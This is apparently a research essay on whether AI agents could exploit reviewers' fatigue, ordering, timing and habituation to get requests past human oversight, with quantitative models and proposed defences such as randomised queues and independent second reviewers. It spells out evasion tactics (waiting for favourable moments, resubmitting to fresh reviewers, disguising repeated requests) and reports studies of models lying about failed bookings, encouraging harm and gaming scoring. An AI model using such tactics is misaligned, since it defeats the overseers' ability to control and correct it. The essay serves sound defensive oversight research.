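| Approval rate under ordinary conditions | Rate after a shift of 0.2 | Extra approvals per 1,000 requests | Relative rise |
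|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 1 | 93% |
| 5% | 7.4% | 24 | 48% |
| 50% | 57.9% | 79 | 16% |
| 95% | 96.7% | 17 | 2% |

Favorable conditions add the most percentage points to the chance of approval in close cases. Conversely, *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* treats a judge's sensitivity to irrelevant factors as a sign of weak preferences about the merits. In relative terms, the weakest requests gain most, since their chances nearly double. Even one extra approval per thousand matters when the request is a command that deletes a company's backups, though it would be trivial for a badly named variable.

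The model is also least reliable at the bottom of the scale, because its predictions there depend on the shape of the bell curve's tail. A reviewer might approve one terrible request in a thousand just by clicking the wrong button. Making the request look slightly better wouldn't change that rate, but a condition that caused more slips would.

The 1% figure is an assumption, and the nurses' results give a rough check on it. A difference of d = 0.05 between two equal groups explains about 0.06% of the variance in their ratings, and the upper limit of 0.10 explains 0.25%. But most of that variance may come from real differences between patients. If occasion noise made up a quarter of the variance, which is a guess, tiredness would explain 0.25% of the noise, or 1% at the upper limit.

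Other effects are larger on this scale. In the code-review experiment, the fall in detection from 57% to 40% is a shift of 0.43. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers would be a shift of 0.69, if all of it was a real change in the testers. The fall from 65% to 5% in the original parole graph would be a shift of 2.0. If position alone caused that fall, a prisoner's place in the session would have to explain at least a third of the judges' occasion noise, even counting from one end of the queue to the other, which is another reason to doubt that the effect was as large as originally reported.

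An agent that can't set a condition might still wait for a good moment. If it could recognise the best of ten ordinary moments, the condition would be 1.5 standard deviations above its mean on average. That would produce a shift of 0.15 and raise the 5% request's chance to 6.8%. Waiting therefore gives the agent much of the benefit of control, provided it knows which moments are good and can delay the work.

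### Setting several conditions together

Five conditions that each explain a separate 1% of the noise together explain only 5% of it. When they vary by chance, they mostly offset one another. Their combined effect has a standard deviation of √5 × 0.1, or 0.22, and would reach 1.0 about once in 260,000 reviews.

An agent that set all five two standard deviations from their means would get a shift of 1.0 every time. Approval would rise from 50% to 84%, from 5% to 26%, or from 0.1% to 1.8%, depending on where it started. So influences that are almost undetectable in ordinary records can still have a large effect when someone controls them all.

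Real conditions probably wouldn't add up so neatly. The model assumes that the agent knows which way to change each condition, but the evidence on heat, tiredness and workload doesn't settle whether they make approval more or less likely. If the agent is right about three of the five conditions and wrong about two, the net shift is 0.2, the same as for a single condition.

The conditions also overlap. Late in the day, a reviewer may be tired, have a long queue and want to go home, so a study of one of these conditions may have measured part of the others' effects too. Someone already skimming because of the queue might not skim any faster because of the hour. Other combinations could have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The studies mostly examined one condition at a time, so they can't show which kind of combination is more common. Extreme settings may also backfire,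 since a reviewer in a very hot room with forty open requests might stop working.

Finally, publication bias has probably inflated the published effects. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of nudges in which the average effect, after correction for that bias, was d = 0.04 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.14). That average covers very different interventions, so it is a poor guide to any particular one. But if the true correlation for each of the five conditions were 0.02 instead of 0.1, setting all five would again produce a total shift of only 0.2.

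### Asking ten times, or asking two people

An agent may not need to influence the reviewer at all if it can keep asking. If each attempt has a chance p of approval and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one approval in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Ten attempts, each with a 5% chance of approval, give a 40% chance of at least one approval. If a favourable condition raises the chance per attempt to 7.4%, the overall chance is about 54%. Repetition therefore adds 35 percentage points to the original 5%, and the favourable condition adds another 14. An agent could get the same 54% without changing the condition by making 15 attempts instead of ten.

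Repeated requests to one person are rarely independent. A reviewer who refused something yesterday is likely to remember, and may be more suspicious the second time. The 5% may also be an average over requests that differ. If half of them have no chance and half have a 10% chance, ten attempts at the same request succeed at least once 33% of the time instead of 40%. If the reviewer would always approve 5% of requests and never approve the rest, repeating a request wouldn't raise its chance of approval at all.

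The decisions of ten different reviewers are closer to independent, especially if none of them knows about the others' refusals. An agent could also change a few lines of a request each time so that the reviewer might not recognise it.

Requiring two approvals lowers the agent's chances. If two independent reviewers must both agree, and the agent has shifted both of them, a 7.4% chance becomes 0.074 × 0.074, or about 0.55%. Without the shift, the chance would be 0.25%, so the condition more than doubles the agent's chances, but from a much lower starting point. At 0.55% per attempt, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 5%, so a second reviewer would roughly cancel the advantage of ten attempts.

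This calculation also depends on the reviewers being independent, and two reviewers can easily make the same mistake. They may read the same uninformative prompt, rely on the same test results or have the same gap in their knowledge. If their impressions have a correlation of 0.5, both approve about 2.1% of the time, nearly four times the figure for independent reviewers. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and follows it, the chance that both approve returns to 7.4%.

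### What self-contradiction reveals

A reviewer's rate of self-contradiction does not necessarily limit how much an agent can sway them by controlling only the conditions, even though the agent has to work with the reviewer's occasion noise. If the reviewer approves a request with probability p on each occasion, two separate answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For a request with a 5% chance of approval, that is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%.

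But 9.5% is only how often chance reverses the answer. The reviewer sometimes approves each of these requests, so some combination of circumstances leads to a yes. An agent with perfect control over those circumstances could reproduce that combination every time, raising approval from 5% to 100% and changing 95% of the decisions. No real agent could have perfect control, since that would include control over the reviewer's passing thoughts. The example shows only that a low rate of contradiction doesn't guarantee a low limit on influence.

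Very different situations can also produce the same overall rate of self-contradiction. Suppose that 19 requests in every 100 are toss-ups and that the answers to the rest never change. The reviewer again contradicts themselves 9.5% of the time, but perfect control would now change only 9.5% of decisions, because only half of the toss-ups would otherwise have been refused. The modest shift of 0.2 would add about 1.5 percentage points to approvals, compared with 2.4 if every request had a 5% chance of approval. A self-contradiction rate is therefore more informative when researchers report it case by case.

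The measured rates vary widely, from about a tenth for the fingerprint examiners to about a third for the handwriting examiners.

People who label text or rate AI outputs fall in a similar range. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, found that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language-labelling tasks. Their review of the field found that researchers rarely report this figure. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), people rating an AI system repeated their answer 82% of the time, though only five questions were repeated.

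The raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were fairly consistent in judging how similar two AI responses were. When they saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, their ratings moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, depending on the question. If they rated in whole points, at most a fifth to a third of the ratings changed.

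These percentages are hard to compare, because a scale with more steps gives people more chances to change their answer.

Some individual contradictions are much larger. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines ratings of the kind developers use in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. One dataset contained 44 cases in which someone had scored exactly the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The gaps averaged 35 points and ran up to 90. One person rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

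We can't estimate a rate from those 44 cases, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. They judged that in 25 of them the content gave the rater no plausible basis for a stable preference, and there is little to gain from controlling how people rate something like a greeting.

The second dataset is more worrying for oversight because people were rating how harmful requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of differently worded requests that the researchers judged equivalent. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Some raters may have seen a real difference between the wordings, so the gaps may not be purely occasion noise. Inattention is a less convincing explanation, since the dataset excluded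 people who failed attention checks.

The less consistent half of the raters were also more lenient, scoring requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Averaging over many raters doesn't remove errors that go in the same direction. Some of the difference could be an artefact, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. But when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of the requests.

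### A program trained to steer choices

The closest experiment to deliberate control comes from Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained programs, which they call adversaries, to steer people in three laboratory tasks. The method had three steps:

1. Record how people behave in the ordinary version of a task, and train a neural network to predict their next choice.
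2. Let the adversary practise on this simulated person, scoring it by how often it gets the behaviour it wants.
3. Test the trained adversary on new people.

The second step matters because the adversary needs far more practice than real participants could provide. All the participants were online workers, who received 40 cents plus, in two of the tasks, a cent for each reward or unit they earned.

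In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and each choice either earned a reward or didn't. The adversary tried to make people prefer one square by deciding in advance which squares would earn a reward on each turn, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The simulated person had chosen it 76.4% of the time.

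In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target square until the player had settled on it. It then assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square, and so would probably miss them. The people in the experiment may therefore have been reasoning sensibly from what they saw. The adversary controlled their evidence about which square was better, so the result doesn't measure the effect of an incidental condition.

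Shani-Narkiss and colleagues swayed players' choices without a trained network, in an international competition that used the same kind of task and recruited 3,521 participants. They wrote their rule by hand, on the theory that people like regular patterns. It gave the target square rewards at predictable, slowly lengthening intervals, and broke off the pattern whenever the player strayed. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time. The competition's organisers nevertheless concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) that quantitative models were the most successful approach overall.

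People also differ in how easily such a program can steer them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues classed 36% of participants as resistant, and found that a model of each person's earlier behaviour partly predicted how susceptible they would be (a correlation of −0.60).

The second task in the study by Dezfouli and colleagues is more relevant, because the adversary changed only the order of events. Participants saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common kind, which made up 90%, and hold back for the rare kind. The adversary chose when the rare shapes appeared but not how many there were, and it had no information about the current participant's responses. It spread the rare shapes through the session, with more towards the end. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

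That is 2.2 extra errors in 350 trials, an increase of 0.6 percentage points, or 23% in relative terms. On the threshold model's scale, the shift is roughly 0.1 to 0.2, depending on how many of the errors involved the rare shapes. So a program that controlled only the order moved people about as much as the single condition in the model. However, the people who saw the random order seem to be the same 770 whose data had trained the simulation. If so, Dezfouli and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two versions, and the groups may have differed.

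In the third task, people played ten rounds of an investment game. Each round, they received 20 units and could pass some to the adversary, which got triple that amount and decided how much to return. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, tended to repay generously at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a player who chose repayments at random. Another, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, narrowed the gap between them. Both adversaries influenced people through rewards, which aren't incidental conditions.

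Dezfouli described the research as theoretical but its implications as "potentially quite staggering" in a statement from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked. The study shows that a program can find ways to steer people without a psychologist's theory of how they choose. It is much weaker evidence about how far a program could steer an expert reviewer.

The choice between the two squares was as close as possible, since both offered the same number of rewards and nothing else distinguished them. A rise from 50% to 70% is a shift of 0.52. If a reviewer responded like a player in the game, the same shift would raise a request's chance of approval from 5% to 13%. But a reviewer can read the code, run the tests or ask a colleague, whereas the players could learn about the squares only through rewards that the adversary controlled.

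The adversaries also specialised in one task and one kind of player. When Dezfouli and colleagues ran an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm on their simulated human instead, the simulated human chose the target only 58.1% of the time. Moving from a game with two squares to a review of unfamiliar software is a much larger change than switching players.

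## Whether an AI could exploit these effects, premise by premise

Dezfouli and colleagues gave their adversaries control of the task, a simulated person to practise on and a score for succeeding. An AI agent at work in a company may have none of these. For incidental conditions to become a way round human oversight, four premises would have to hold:

1. The AI controls conditions that affect its overseers' judgements.
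2. It can learn which settings work in its favour.
3. It has a reason to use them, or its training pushes it that way.
4. The resulting shifts change outcomes that matter.

The premises also have to hold for the same condition. Almost no agent can control room temperature, but a long run of harmless prompts comes much closer to meeting all the premises.

### Control over the conditions

Agents have the most control over order, batch size and timing, and the search for efficient schedules may give software more control over them. Wang and colleagues modelled agents sharing one person and proved that the best question to answer next depends on all the questions waiting, so ranking each agent's question separately won't always give the best order. That favours a central controller with access to the whole queue. In the model, the controller has information about whether the person is available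 before it picks a question, but none about how tired they are. A real system that logged response times would also have some evidence of fatigue.

Agents also influence how much overseers have to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper, argues that developers build agents to present their work on the agents' terms, and that overseers must follow a large and varied stream of information.

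The main objection is that a person may not review a request when the agent submits it. An agent may submit a change at 5:40, but the reviewer can open it the next morning, after two others that looked more urgent. Wang and colleagues cite an internal Anthropic study in which employees built tools to sort the competing requests they got from agents. Some people have stopped approving individual steps. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent run for long stretches but interrupt it more often during complex tasks, so they choose when to step in.

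This is a good objection for work that waits in a queue. It is weaker for a permission prompt that halts the agent while its user is at the keyboard, because the user then judges the request almost as soon as the agent makes it. Users can also interrupt only if they notice that something is wrong, and they can notice only what the agent's display shows them.

Automation removes many of these moments. In Claude Code's default mode, a program now checks each action, and Anthropic reports that the share of dangerous commands it blocked did not fall as sessions got longer. The user has to approve actions again if the program blocks three in a row or twenty in a session. By then the requests are more suspicious than usual, so the user has more reason to expect a bad one.

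A coding agent normally has no connection to the heating in its reviewer's office, and reviewers who work from home are in different buildings. The premise would hold for room climate only if an AI system both ran a building and needed approvals from the people inside it.

### Learning what works

Suppose an agent wants to know whether its requests do better in the afternoon. It can send some in the morning and some in the afternoon, then compare the approval rates. The number of decisions it needs in each group is approximately:

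n = 16p(1 − p)/δ²

Here p is the average approval rate and δ is the difference to detect, both as fractions. The 16 comes from the usual standards of a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Meeting both standards requires the difference to be about 2.8 times its standard error, and 2 × 2.8² is roughly 16.

For a shift of 1 percentage point around a 50% approval rate, n is 16 × 0.25/0.0001, or 40,000 decisions per group. The table applies the formula to some of the effects in earlier sections. The last column assumes an agent that gets 100 decisions a day and splits them between two groups.

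| Effect | Decisions per group | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1-point shift at a 50% approval rate | 40,000 | 800 |
| 1-point shift at a 97% approval rate | 4,700 | 93 |
| 3.3-point shift at 50%, as for some asylum judges | 3,700 | 73 |
| 8-point shift at 73%, as for loan officers on flat pay | 500 | 10 |
| Fall from 57% to 40%, as for defects in the last file | 140 | 3 |
| Fall from 17% to 5%, as for dangerous commands late in a session | 110 | 2 |

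An agent working with one reviewer could therefore never learn most of the small effects, because the reviewer would change jobs, or the developer would replace the agent, before the 800 days had passed.

An agent could learn the large effects from relatively few decisions, but testing them directly would be risky. To detect the fall in refusals from 17% to 5%, it would have to submit 220 dangerous commands. At those rates, reviewers would refuse about 24 of them, and a single refused attempt to wipe a database might be enough to get the agent shut down. Practising on harmless requests would be safer, but it wouldn't show how reviewers respond to harmful ones.

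Confounding could mislead the agent as easily as it misled researchers. To avoid that, the agent would have to randomise when it submits its work, and holding back finished work would slow it down.

The best reply is that an agent can learn from many reviewers, because a developer can pool the decisions of everyone who uses its product. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests edits while a programmer types and handles more than 400 million requests a day. At that rate, 80,000 requests arrive in about 17 seconds. Not every request leads to a suggestion, and one person's decisions aren't independent of each other, but even a thousand times as many requests would arrive in about five hours.

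This model learns when to make a suggestion as well as what to suggest. In a simplified version of the training, it scores 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it and 0 if it shows nothing. Showing a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected score only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

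That is a sensible way to avoid annoying people, and Jackson and colleagues don't report that the model uses the time of day or any sign of tiredness. But a suggestion can score higher either because it is better or because it is shown at a better moment. Suppose programmers accept a mediocre suggestion 24% of the time in the morning and 26% in the afternoon. Its average score is −0.01 in the morning and +0.01 in the afternoon, so a model that had the time of day as an input would learn to show it only in the afternoon. Jackson and colleagues also describe an older filter in GitHub Copilot, another coding tool, whose eleven inputs included whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion.

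Pooling data across reviewers reveals only effects that point the same way for most people. If half of reviewers compensate for their last decision and half carry their strictness over to the next case, the two effects will mostly cancel out in the average. The agent would then have to learn about each reviewer separately, which pooling was meant to avoid.

An agent could also act on weaker evidence than the formula requires. If the true difference in approval rates between two times of day were 1 percentage point, an agent that had seen 1,000 decisions at each time would pick the better one about 67% of the time. Compared with choosing at random, this would raise the average approval rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

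A model can also learn during a task, without further training. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, had GPT-4 write posts for Twitter and told it after each one whether a simulated audience found the new post more engaging than the last. Over 11 rounds, the posts became more engaging and also more toxic. Asking the model to avoid toxicity reduced the problem but did not remove it. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, but no model could find a 1-point effect in 11 approvals, because they contain too little information. An agent could learn only something obvious that quickly, for example that a certain reviewer approves everything sent after five o'clock.

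Finally, an AI could rely on published research instead of running its own experiments, but much of that research would mislead it. An agent that relied on the original asylum study would choose a cool room, while the estimate from Spamann's larger sample is slightly in the opposite direction. Findings about habituation and rare targets are safer to use because researchers have found similar patterns in several settings.

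*Learning to Lie* (2025) compared a model of behaviour inspired by earlier research with one fitted to data, in an experiment on 25 teams of people. An AI assistant behaved normally for ten rounds, then tried to damage the team's decisions for fifteen. It used the research-inspired model with 12 teams and the fitted model with 13. It did harm with both and more with the fitted one, but with so few teams, the difference could easily be chance. The experiment also did not test incidental conditions, because the assistant took part in the team's decisions.

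### A reason to do it

An AI might deliberately exploit its reviewers' circumstances. If it had an aim that its overseers would block, it could reason that a tired reviewer is less likely to block it. It might also exploit those circumstances without a plan, because its training had reinforced whatever came before an approval. The behaviour could look the same from outside, but the evidence for the two is very different, and most of it concerns training.

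*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can improve their scores by changing the people or data they encounter. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by learning about its readers, or by driving away the ones who are hard to predict. The paper calls the incentive to make such changes hidden if the system behaves as though it weren't there. Its main finding is that changing the training method can expose a hidden incentive, even if the score stays the same.

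They showed this with a small game. In each round, an agent chooses to cooperate or defect, and its score depends on that choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Score for defecting now | Score for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always scores half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round's score. An agent trained to maximise only its current score should therefore defect, and with simple training it did. Krueger and colleagues then trained many agents at once and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large groups often learned to cooperate, because selection favoured agents whose scores included the benefit of having cooperated earlier.

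Training an agent to optimize only for its current request may not be enough to protect oversight. Such an agent has no incentive to prepare a reviewer with fifty harmless prompts. But if its developer tries several versions and keeps the ones with the most approvals over a month, the developer may select a version that happens to do this. This prediction extrapolates from a toy simulation. In a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, the same training method changed readers' interests faster, but Krueger and colleagues had built the simulation so that interests could change.

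Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, where a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, it learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs.

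The models could also be selective. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved well with nearly everyone else. In principle, a model could use signs of a reviewer's tiredness in the same way.

Removing one bad behaviour sometimes produced another. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter bad conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking. If developers train away flattery and deception, an AI might still raise its ratings through timing, though nobody seems to have tested this.

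The study's relevance to reviewers' circumstances is limited because its users were simulated and could not get physically tired, and because its conversations were only one or two steps long. Habituating a reviewer might take fifty steps, but in exploratory runs of up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

Williams and colleagues raise a stronger objection themselves. Developers mostly train models on ratings from paid annotators, and the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer, including whether they have slept. It also can't choose when they work. Training can reinforce only what the model controls, which here is the answer. Even so, a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year found that ordinary training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more convincing to real evaluators.

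The objection is weaker for models trained while people use them, since these models do affect when people get requests. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding agent whose developer, Cursor, can release a retrained version every five hours. Part of the agent's score came from the edits it made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling, but Cursor noticed and changed the scoring.

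This is the closest real example, because the agent changed what it asked of people, and when, for a reason unrelated to their needs. But it was exploiting a fault in the scoring, and nothing suggests that it took advantage of anyone's tiredness.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done will complain. That is true only of tricks that users notice. If a user approved an edit because it was late and they wanted to go home, the approval would enter the training data as a success unless a later signal, such as the user undoing the edit, corrected it.

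*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human preferences increases sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, when agreeable answers are over-represented among the high-scoring answers that the model already gives. By analogy, for training to reinforce good timing, an agent's requests would already have to vary in timing, and the well-timed ones would have to be over-represented among those approved. Suppose an agent sends half its requests late in the day, and reviewers approve 51% of those and 50% of the rest. Late requests then make up 50.5% of the approved ones. This excess would give training very little to amplify, and differences in the quality of the requests could easily hide it. Training would have much more to amplify if good timing cut refusals from 17% to 5%.

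No published study appears to have shown a model manipulating its reviewers' fatigue or schedule, either deliberately or as a result of training. The evidence that models deliberately manipulate people in other ways is hard to interpret. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason privately before answering, the models often seemed willing to manipulate users, usually for the users' supposed benefit. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

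The motive could also come from a human attacker, since an agent under an attacker's influence needs no aim of its own. The attacker may already know which conditions make people careless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue, another name for habituation to approval prompts.

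### Whether the shifts would matter

A mistake would be worst in a case such as an agent asking a committee of three to let it switch off the safety system at a power station. The members are rested and have a week to read the request, and all three must agree. If each has a 1% chance of approving it by mistake, and their mistakes are independent, all three will approve it by mistake one time in a million.

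In the threshold model, one favourable condition shifts a reviewer's impression by 0.2. That would raise each member's chance of a mistake to about 1.7% and the committee's to about 5 in a million. The committee figure assumes that the three members make mistakes independently, which is rare. Suppose there is also one chance in 10,000 that all of them rely on the same faulty test report. The total risk would then be about 101 in a million without the favourable condition and about 105 in a million with it. An organisation worried about this request should therefore put most of its effort into the test report.

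If the agent could set five conditions at once, for a shift of 1.0, each member's chance would be about 9% and the committee's would be nearly 800 in a million. That is a serious increase, but unlike the alert committee in the example, these members would be hurried, overloaded or worn out, and their colleagues would probably notice. The agent would also have had no chance to practise, because requests like this are so rare.

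Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests in a year, each for slightly wider access to some company system, and no single approval matters much. All of them are close cases that reviewers approve half the time. A 1-percentage-point increase in the approval rate gives the agent 100 extra approvals, and a shift of 0.2 in the threshold model gives it about 790.

How much the total matters depends on whether the approvals build on each other. An extra 790 badly named variables would be a nuisance, but an extra 790 permissions that nobody withdraws could give the agent access to most of the company. Ratings that developers use for training also accumulate, since a small bias in thousands of them can change how the next model behaves.

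Some approvals also remove the need for later ones. If a user clicks "don't ask again" at a careless moment, the agent doesn't have to wait for another such moment to run the same kind of command. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had switched off permission checks at some point or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. The share with a standing rule that allows some shell commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

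Some evidence suggests that reviewers drift towards approval without anyone pushing them. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed code from AI agents. Their approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub Copilot's agent and 3.8 points for Devin. Among reviewers whose rate changed by at least 5 points, 65% became more lenient and 35% stricter. Reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which fits habituation better than the other possible explanations, that the agents improved or that reviewers learned to trust them for good reasons.

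A slow accumulation is hard to catch because the formula for learning also applies to the organisation. A company that compared 10,000 decisions from one year with 10,000 from the next would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, so it couldn't tell a 1-point rise from chance. An effect too small for the agent to discover is also too small for the company to detect in its own records, but it could still do harm if training or an attacker had led the agent to exploit it.

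People who approve an agent's actions one at a time sometimes let serious harm through. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, the agent had done something the user had not explicitly asked for that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a live database. In sessions with the automated check, the figure was 2.4%. Users had chosen their own mode and the sample included only flagged sessions, so the gap may not be due to the mode. The figures also don't show whether the users were tired, rushed or unable to tell what a command would do.

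### Compared with talking people round

An AI could also try to influence its overseers by arguing with them, and there is much better evidence that this works. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models. The conversations moved their opinions by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 16 points when the researchers combined the most persuasive methods. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports smaller or similar effects in real elections. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about 4 points, and chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10.

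The 2026 Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues tested a model on about 10,000 people in Britain, India and the United States. When prompted to manipulate, the model could change people's beliefs and behavior, though results varied by topic and country.

These figures are hard to compare with approval rates, because a 9-point change in opinion is not the same as a 9-point change in the share of people who say yes. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, which is a guess, the average conversation in the British study would have shifted them by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. That is more than the 0.2 assumed for a single condition in the threshold model, far more than the effect of tiredness on the Swedish nurses, and a little less than the 0.43 for a defect in the last file of a code review.

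Wen and colleagues' experiment is closer to oversight, because people had a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After the model had trained on human feedback, the rate at which they accepted its wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 for programming problems. These effects are about as large as the largest from order or long sessions, and they came from what the model wrote.

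So an agent that could argue freely would probably gain more from what it wrote than from when it sent it. It might use both, and a misleading explanation may work better on someone with forty requests open, though none of these experiments tested the combination. But a misleading explanation is easier to catch, because a colleague or a monitoring program can read it and flag it. An accurate request sent at ten to six contains nothing to flag, and a pattern in the timing would show up only in a comparison of hundreds of requests.

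## Ways to protect reviewers' judgements

An organisation can stop an agent from choosing when to reach its reviewers, even though it can't keep the reviewers from getting tired. People can decide when a reviewer sees the agent's requests, in what order and how many at a time, or they can randomise those choices.

### Order, batches and timing

The largest test of changing the order of cases took place in English breast screening, where two readers examine every batch of mammograms, normally in the same order. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (2016), Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues suspected that both readers grew less alert towards the end of a batch and missed the same cancers. For about half of the batches, chosen at random, the two readers worked in opposite orders.

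The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 centres. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders differed and 0.87% when they matched. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which excludes the 0.05-point gain (one extra cancer per 2,000 women) the team had hoped for.

Opposite orders probably didn't help because there was no decline to offset. Readers were about as likely to detect a cancer in the fortieth case as in the first. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that performance in breast screening mostly improved with time on task. It gives several possible reasons, including that readers can take as long as they need and may care more about what they find than people in laboratory tests of alertness do.

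Position did affect how many healthy women the readers called back for more tests. On average, a reader wanted to recall 6.4% of women who came first in a batch and 4.6% of those who came fortieth. The decline is smaller in the team's statistical model, which adjusts for age and earlier screening. There the odds of recall fall by 11%, which would take 6.4% to about 5.7%. The recall rate depended on position even though software had chosen at random whether each batch ran forwards or backwards.

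Randomising the order of items doesn't remove the effect of order on reviewers' judgements, but it stops anyone from exploiting it. In the code-review experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, reviewers found 57% of defects in the first file and 40% in the last. An agent that always put its defective file last would get the defect past 60% of reviewers. If software randomly placed that file first or last, the defect would get past 51.5% on average. Reviewers would be no more careful, and identical defects could still get different verdicts, but the agent would lose its 8.5-point advantage.

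The scheduling policy that Wang and colleagues simulated saved money by choosing which question a person answered first. Shuffling all the requests completely at random would lose that saving. A reasonable compromise is for people to set a few levels of urgency and for software to shuffle the requests within each level.

A shuffled queue can still contain fifty harmless requests and one bad one, so it also needs a limit on how many requests an agent can have open at once. Holding non-urgent requests until a fixed hour would make the time of submission irrelevant, though the agent would sometimes sit idle. The queue should also show reviewers any earlier refusals. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. If a new reviewer sees that second attempt without its history, the agent gets another chance at approval.

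The evidence on limiting the length of a review session is mixed. EU rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss aviation-security research centre CASRA, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload detected 2% fewer prohibited items after ten minutes, and the decline then accelerated. But a study cited in the work on breast screening found only limited evidence of a decline among 22 screeners who set their own pace.

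There is better evidence for giving reviewers enough time than for making them wait. Patent examiners granted fewer weak patents when they had more hours for each application. People miss more targets in a search when the targets are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that a forced delay before answering did not eliminate these extra misses in the laboratory. Disabling an "approve" button for ten seconds may therefore achieve very little.

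### A second reviewer

A second reviewer who judges independently catches problems that the first one misses. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* describes a Dutch series of 99,013 mammograms in which the first reader's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. A second reader, who could not see the first one's decisions, added 82 more, an increase of 13%. The second reader recalled another 612 women, of whom about one in seven had cancer, compared with one in five of the women the first reader had recalled. A second reviewer of an agent's requests would probably also refuse some good requests that the first had approved.

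The gain depends on the two readers deciding separately. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used data from the English trial to compare second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who couldn't. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader had seen no problem, being able to see the decision made no difference.

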